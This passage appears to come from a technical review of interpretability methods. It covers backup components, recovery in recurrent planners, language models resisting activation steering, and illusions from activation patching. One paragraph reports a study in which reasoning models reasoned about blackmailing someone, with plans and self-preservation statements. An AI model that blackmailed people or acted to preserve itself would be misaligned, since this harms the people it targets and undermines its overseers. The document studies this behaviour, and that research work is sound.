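For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = −1. An experimenter who compared only the intact model with an ablated one might conclude that the component had changed roles to rescue the answer. Measurements at intermediate doses would show that its contribution had followed the same rule throughout.

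Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at λ = +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. At these new doses, the typical error was 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance (R²), depending on the model. In the part of GPT-2 Small where researchers first saw backup heads, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the linear law, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked for it, so it cannot be the main cause there.

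These results are good evidence that a standing connection can produce what looks like self-repair, but they cover only one true-or-false task, measured at one position in the text. The researchers also chose components whose output visibly favoured or disfavoured words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. Outside the range from −1 to +1, the responses level off. Ahmad and colleagues point out that their test shows the response is smooth, but that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

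The lines can also hide sudden changes because they show average contributions over hundreds of prompt pairs. Suppose a component switches on suddenly in every pair, but at doses spread evenly from λ = +1 down to λ = −1. A quarter of the pairs will have switched by λ = 0.5 and half by λ = 0, so the average will form a straight line even though the contribution jumps in every pair.

### A line or a step

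The dose law suggests a way to distinguish a standing counterweight from a detector that switches on at a threshold. A counterweight should respond in proportion to the intervention from the smallest dose, while a detector should do nothing until the dose reaches the threshold and then respond suddenly. Ahmad and colleagues did not test dead-end signals, so applying the law to them is an inference.

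The backup in the first example is a counterweight, since B = 1 − 0.8A. The table compares it with a backup that stays off until the wall signal falls below 0.6.

| Wall signal removed | Counterweight | Backup with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1 |

A full ablation tests only the first and last rows, where the two are hard to tell apart. The experimenter can distinguish them in the middle rows, but only if they examine individual runs before averaging.

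A step in the response would be evidence of a detector that responds to a failure, but a straight line would not be evidence against backtracking, because the DRC may retract paths gradually. In the earlier illustration, a path channel holds 0.6 at an open square and −0.4 at a wall, and a connection with a weight of 0.8 carries the value to the neighbouring square. At doses of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the channel would contribute 0.28, 0.08 and −0.32 to that square. These values fall on a straight line with no threshold, and the DRC is thought to withdraw a failed path in this same way.

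A step in the response can also arise without a detector, because competition between two routes can turn a graded loss into a sudden change in the decoded plan. The experimenter should therefore measure the response both beside the wall and at the branch point. A linear response beside the wall and a step at the branch point would fit a graded signal that triggers competition.

### Recovery over time in recurrent networks

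Compensation in a single pass through a language model runs from earlier layers to later ones. In a recurrent network, it can also develop over time. The equations that Taufeeque and colleagues give for the DRC show how, because the encoded board enters them again on every tick. For the output gate, the equation is

o = tanh(W_e ∗ e + W_1 ∗ h_below + W_2 ∗ h_before + b)

Here e is the encoded board, h_below is the hidden state of the layer below, h_before is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick, b is a constant, and ∗ is convolution. The lowest layer receives the top layer's state from the previous tick instead of h_below. A pulse in the hidden state alters h_before for one tick but leaves e unchanged. If the board shows an open passage, e can help restore the activity that the pulse removed.

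A network could undo most of a disturbance within a few ticks. Suppose an activation's next value is half its current value plus 0.3 from the board, so it normally settles at 0.6. If a pulse sets it to −0.4, its values on the next three ticks are 0.10, 0.35 and 0.475. An experimenter who read the network only once per game step (every three ticks) would see just one eighth of the original disturbance. The same process could undo a pulse that suppresses a real dead-end signal.

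A clamp prevents recovery at the activation it controls, since the experimenter overwrites any correction. A lasting change doesn't show that the network would have kept the false signal without the clamp, because the clamp prevented the network's old plan from returning. Other activations can still compensate. These predictions follow from the equations, not from a measured comparison of pulses and clamps.

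This rebuilding also affects how to interpret the 57.6% fall in solved levels after Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the path channels. The network could recompute the easy parts of the plan from the board, so the stored plan may have carried more information than the fall suggests.

### Language models that resist steering

A language model can also recover while an intervention is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and mathematical tasks while steering them towards an unrelated topic on every token they generated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

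Another language model divided the responses into attempts and scored each for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. Four smaller models did this in less than 1% of responses. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart, so the intervention caused the restarts. The effect was greatest at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering did not push the model off topic and strong steering made its text incoherent.

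McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether a response matched its question. When they set these features to zero, the share of responses with more than one attempt fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Ablating random features of similar activity did not reduce the share of successful corrections. The 26 features therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts occurred without them. Backup features might have compensated for the loss, or the remaining restarts might have a separate cause, such as the visible text.

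To test the effect of the visible text alone, the researchers gave the off-topic opening to the same model without steering. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Reading irrelevant text is therefore enough to make the model restart, even if it doesn't detect that someone has changed its activations.

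Another experiment tested why the model stayed on topic afterwards. The scores below are averages over 447 successful recoveries, and steering was active in every condition.

| Text before the scored continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| Relevant text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Recent relevant text explains about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that resist the steering. Selection may also contribute, because they chose episodes in which the model's own correction had improved its answer but did not apply that filter to the continuations in the other two conditions. Generating new continuations from the point just after "Wait" would reduce the advantage this gives the original corrections.

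This recovery is closer to a restart than to an internal backtrack. Something marks the response as wrong, and the model then produces a better one. The off-topic text is enough to signal the error, and the score counts new attempts without checking whether the model kept any part of the old one. Some of the steered content can survive, as when the corrected explanation of probability still mentioned Snell's law, a law of optics. The experimenter also supplied the "plan" that the model dropped.

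When researchers inject a false dead-end signal into a language model and count how often it writes "wait", the word may appear because the injection made the text worse, not because the model processed the signal as a dead end. A suitable control would steer the model towards an unrelated topic at a strength that harms the text equally. Only uses of "wait" beyond those in the control would be evidence that the dead-end signal itself had an effect.

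### Reasoning steps that come back

Models can also compensate when a sentence is removed from their written reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed sentences from reasoning traces and let the models continue from the gap. The models often restated the same idea later. A single removal could therefore make an important step seem unimportant, just as a backup detector can hide the role of the first detector.

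The researchers measured a sentence's resilience by the number of times they had to resample the text before its content stopped returning. They compared the final answers from the original run with those from runs where the content never returned. In a scenario that gave four reasoning models an opportunity to blackmail someone, removing a sentence once made all types of sentence seem about equally important. After the researchers excluded runs in which the removed content returned, sentences that formed a plan had more influence than the others. Statements about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect.

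This correction can introduce its own bias. Suppose a model decides against blackmail for an unrelated reason and so never writes the plan again. This run will stay in the analysis because the plan is absent, and researchers may attribute the change in the answer to the missing plan. Comparing runs that have the same text for some distance after the gap would reduce the problem but require many more samples.

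When a model writes a step again after the experimenter deleted it, it does so because the surrounding text still leads to the same idea. This is not backtracking, because the model did not have to find anything wrong with the step. If the deleted step was a mistake, the model would be repeating it rather than retracting it.

Adding text can also have less effect than it first appears. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences, such as expressions of doubt, into the blackmail reasoning. The next few lines changed direction in 64.7% of cases, yet most insertions had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Some models may have returned to their earlier plan, while others may have reached the same decision by a different route. Sentences that the model could plausibly have written at that point had larger effects on the final decision. On mathematics problems, however,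 models ignored their own sentences in the next few lines more often than handwritten ones (32.3% compared with 9.2%), so the best kind of insertion may depend on the task.

In a test from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered between 95.9% and 98.3% of logic problems correctly, whether the researchers inserted one wrong continuation or five in a row. Final accuracy does not show whether the model rejected each error and returned to the step before it, ignored the insertions, or solved the problem again.

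### Remedies and their costs

**Joint suppression** can expose a backup by disabling both detectors at once. In the first example, this is the only intervention that stops the retraction. In the true-or-false models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing both neurons moved more of the later components than changing either one, because when only one was changed, the other still carried part of the signal. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of candidates. The DRC's six channels for rightward box moves make 15 pairs and 63 combinations of one or more. Removing more components also does more general damage, so each combination needs a control that removes the same number of unrelated components.

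Holding later components at their unperturbed values prevents them from compensating. If the experimenter suppresses the wall detector and holds the backup at 0.2, A + B is only 0.2, so the plan stays. This shows what the wall detector contributes when the backup can't respond, while an ordinary ablation shows whether the network can still drop the plan without it.

The experimenter should hold only the suspected backup at its recorded value, because a retraction is itself a change in later activity and freezing everything would prevent it. In a recurrent network, the recorded values become less suitable as the edited run moves away from the original, so this method works best for the first few ticks. For language models, Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed, avoiding ablation to zero, or using path patching, which changes a signal along one connection without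 changing the component's other outputs. These methods can still combine activations that never occur together naturally.

A dose ladder repeats the intervention at several strengths. It can reveal gradual compensation, a threshold, or an effect that appears only at intermediate doses. The steering study by McKenzie and colleagues shows why calibration matters. When they chose the strength separately for each feature, 7.4% of responses contained more than one attempt. When they used the same strengths for all features, the highest rate was 2.7%, because a given strength was too weak for some features and too strong for others. A ladder with five doses needs five times as many runs as a single dose, and each dose needs its own sham control.

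Comparing pulses with clamps shows whether a change survives once the network can correct it. One design would hold the false signal for 1, 3, 9 or 15 ticks, then release it and track how the plan changes. If the old plan always returns at the same speed, the network is probably rebuilding it from the board. If the change lasts only after the longer clamps, the network may need that much time to store a new plan. A lasting change could still come from competition, and long clamps favour the intact route whatever the mechanism.

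Early readouts measure the effect before the network has had time to compensate. In the DRC, the experimenter would record the neighbouring path squares on the first tick after the edit. Convolutions carry information only a short distance at a time, so a distant backup should respond later than a nearby one. The separation is imperfect because the DRC also feeds each channel's average and maximum back into its computation, which lets some information cross the board faster. In a language model, the experimenter could measure next-token probabilities before the model has written any new text that it might react to. In both cases, an early reading can catch the start of a retraction but not its end. The experimenter still has to follow the plan to the branch point, and the longer this takes, the more time the network has to compensate.

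## Effects caused by the intervention method itself

An intervention can make a network withdraw part of its plan in a way it never would by itself. In an invented example, a network carries negative values back along a path. Each square passes on 80% of the value, and a planned square disappears if it receives a value below −0.2. A wall produces only −0.2, so the square next to it receives −0.16 and stays in the plan. If an experimenter writes −0.5 at square 9 of the open maze, squares 8, 7, 6 and 5 receive −0.400, −0.320, −0.256 and −0.205, and disappear in that order. Square 4 receives −0.164 and stays. The readings match a backtrack to the fork, but this network doesn't retract plans at walls. Moving the fork would show that the match is a coincidence, because writing −0.5 would still remove four squares.

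### Activations outside the natural range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common intervention methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations from learned features, and swapping learned subspaces. All three shifted activations away from those the network naturally produces. This shift is harmless to many conclusions if later computation ignores it, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

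They illustrate the second case with a small network. Its input is a state (a, b, c, d), and it has three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

A state belongs to class A if its units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. The average difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
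|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus the difference | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus the difference | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference turns both B states into A. In the first case, it does so only through u₃, which is zero in every natural state. If A meant "dead end", an experimenter would appear to have found the dead-end signal, even though u₃ never responds to a dead end.

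Grant and colleagues then move the edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The sum falls to zero, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. The test isn't conclusive, because both edited states move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so the second one also loses its effect, although it never used u₃. That point is the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A. Averaging a dead-end vector over several kinds of dead end could likewise produce a state that matches none of them, which is another reason to analyse each kind separately.

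### The subspace patching illusion

Subspace patching copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can use a silent pathway while appearing to replace a variable the network uses. Their simplest example has three hidden units and returns its input, x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

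The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the input to the output.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as changing the input to 5 would give, but the third unit still holds 1. The chosen direction correlates with the input because of the first unit and affects the output because of the second.

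Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. The correct answer is the name that appears only once. The researchers trained one direction to carry the order of the names in an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributed little to the task, and another in the residual stream for comparison. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead in logits. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

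| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part connected to later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, the direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole layer's activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual stream direction passes both tests. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require anything the layer has learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes information and another that reads it.

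### The reply and later work

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test for an illusion also rules out good explanations. In the three-unit network, patching from 5 into 1 along the third unit correctly gives 5. Keeping only the part of this direction that is connected to the output gives 1.8, so a direction that does carry the signal appears illusory.

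That result depends on the vector's length. The connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues use it at that length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the subspace it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling gives a hidden state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third unit passes the test, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse. The illusory direction also passes, because its connected part points the same way. The rescaled test therefore can't distinguish the two in this network, where Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial because rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles.

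The results from GPT-2 are therefore more important. Wu and colleagues object that the patch in the MLP layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model answers correctly in 91.6% of cases on the original task. They also criticise the measure because it can give about 50% when the model's answer stays the same, for example when the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by pointing out that several components often share a task, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

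The objections weaken the claim that the MLP direction controls the answer, but they don't explain why that direction has a larger effect than the whole layer. The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel, though Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely. Even then, the layer would have little net effect in normal runs. A retraction caused by intervening on such a direction would not be evidence that the network normally retracts plans that way.

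*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by choosing subspaces that share little information with each other, instead of those with the largest effect. It also patches in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that patching even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% compared with 123.6%). Patching a direction that the network uses can therefore still exaggerate that direction's normal influence.

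### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction has a related problem when researchers learn the map between a network and an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* used flexible maps to align an algorithm for the names task with the randomly initialised networks mentioned earlier, and even with small trained language models that had failed to learn the task. The proof behind these results assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every output. The map can then supply the computation that the network lacks. With a flexible enough map, researchers might find p, K and c in a network that has never planned a route.

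Allowing only linear maps reduces this freedom but could hide a real signal. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but it cites small recurrent networks that store symbol sequences non-linearly. The DRC is also recurrent, so a linear search might miss part of its state. *Parasite Features* reports a similar trade-off even among linear maps. The most restricted ones failed on harder tasks, while more flexible ones were more likely to find spurious pathways.

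*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement with an algorithm under matching interventions does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A network could match the backtracking model overall although the activity labelled c is not its dead-end signal.

A useful control would be to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the copy also passes the backtracking tests, the results reflect the map more than the network.

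### A dead-end vector that also selects the other route

A vector computed from natural dead ends can also contain the network's next choice. Suppose the open route is on the right in every blocked level used to compute it. The activations at a dead end might then include both a signal that the path is blocked and support for going right. If these average 1 and 0.8 in the blocked levels, and 0 and 0.2 in the open ones, the vector is the difference, (1, 0.6). In the open maze, the 0.6 could make the network switch to the right passage even if the first component had no effect.

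Adding a mirror image of every level would cancel the support for a particular side, but not a general command to switch, which would be the same on both sides. A corridor with no other route could separate this command from a dead-end signal. The dead-end signal should still shorten the path, while the switch command would have no alternative to select.

Another test uses a fork with three passages. The experimenter would first block the preferred passage and see which one the network tries next. Writing the vector into the version with that passage open should lead to the same choice. If the network always goes right instead, the vector probably encodes a direction.

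### Why a good probe can be a poor way to change a plan

Work on the DRC directly compares reading a plan with changing it. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 10,000 transitions and tried to make the agent take a different action than it otherwise would have, intervening either through probes or directly on the channels that hold the plan.

| Plan edited | Success through probes | Success through channels |
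|---|---|---|
| Box movements | 82.5% ± 2.5 | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent movements | 20.7% ± 0.7 | 53.2% ± 2.1 |

They explain that the probes weighted both path channels and channels that only correlate with the plan. Suppose a path channel and an inert channel always rise and fall together. A probe can weight them equally and still predict the plan perfectly. But adding a vector of length 1 in the probe's direction changes each channel by only 0.71, and the change to the inert channel has no effect. If the second channel instead had another function, the edit could disturb that function too.

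For box movements, the error ranges overlap, so the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from the agent's movements. Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent channels score low because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. They did not exclude the cases where it is. The same limit should apply to the probes, so it does not explain the gap between 20.7% and 53.2%. A direct test would set the probe's weights outside the path channels to zero, restore the vector to its original length, and repeat the intervention. If the explanation is right, the success rate should rise.

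A probe could detect dead ends accurately even if adding its vector barely changes the network's own dead-end signal. The network might therefore have such a signal even when adding the vector fails to cause a retraction. The reverse can also happen. Ward, Lin and colleagues' backtracking vector steered a reasoning model well but predicted poorly where it would backtrack.

### Checks and their limits

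Copying values from natural dead ends avoids numbers that the network never produces, but it can still create unnatural combinations. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case where the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Copying all the wall-responsive channels together keeps their values consistent with one another, but the neighbouring squares will still hold values from an open route, so the state of the whole board may still be unnatural.

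Random control vectors of the same norm, one of the sham conditions used to check for a false signal, do not rule out a dormant pathway, because most random directions will barely activate it. An edit can also work through the wrong unit even when it is smaller than a natural change, as *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes. In the three-unit network, the illusory patch changed the hidden state by (2, 2, 0), which has length 2.8, while the natural difference between the two runs was (4, 0, 4), which has length 5.7.

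Patching the whole state revealed the problem in GPT-2's MLP layer but would not reveal it in the three-unit network, because the whole state there includes the third unit and the patch also gives 5. The DRC's hidden state contains the real plan, so a whole-state patch could succeed for the same reason. The experimenter should also look for channels that become active after the edit but stay inactive at natural dead ends. This check can expose an unusual pathway, but not one that natural dead ends also activate for another purpose.

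An experimenter can measure how natural an edited state is by comparing its distance from the nearest natural dead end with the usual distance between dead ends on different levels. Grant and colleagues compare whole sets of activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, the average distance needed to move one set of points onto the other. In an artificial task, they trained a map to keep edited states close to natural ones, which reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while about 99.9% of swaps still succeeded. Maps with smaller distances also tended to do better on classes they had not seen. But distance treats every direction alike, so a large change may have no effect while a small one can activate a sensitive pathway. Grant and colleagues therefore claim only that staying close to natural states reduces the risk.

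Testing on new levels can show whether a learned direction has only memorised its training examples. Wu and colleagues raise this concern about a factual recall experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. In the names task, however, the illusory direction worked on new names and sentences, and the flexible maps for untrained models also worked on examples outside their training data. Success on new levels therefore doesn't rule out a dormant pathway or an overly flexible map. The new levels should include other kinds of dead end, because rotated copies of the old ones would be a weak test.

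The experimenter should also check that the edit leaves unrelated abilities intact. When Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context value to their small network, the same edit produced class A in some contexts and the third class in others. For context values between 0.75 and 1, only the edited network made this error. For the DRC, the experimenter would check that the agent still avoids walls, plans routes for the other three boxes, and solves levels without dead ends at its usual rate.

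No experiment can cover every context, and an intervention can leave the network's abilities intact while still acting through an illusory pathway. A change in another box's route is not always a sign of damage, because a real retraction might free a corridor for that box. The experimenter would have to compare the change with what happens to the other boxes when the network meets a natural dead end.
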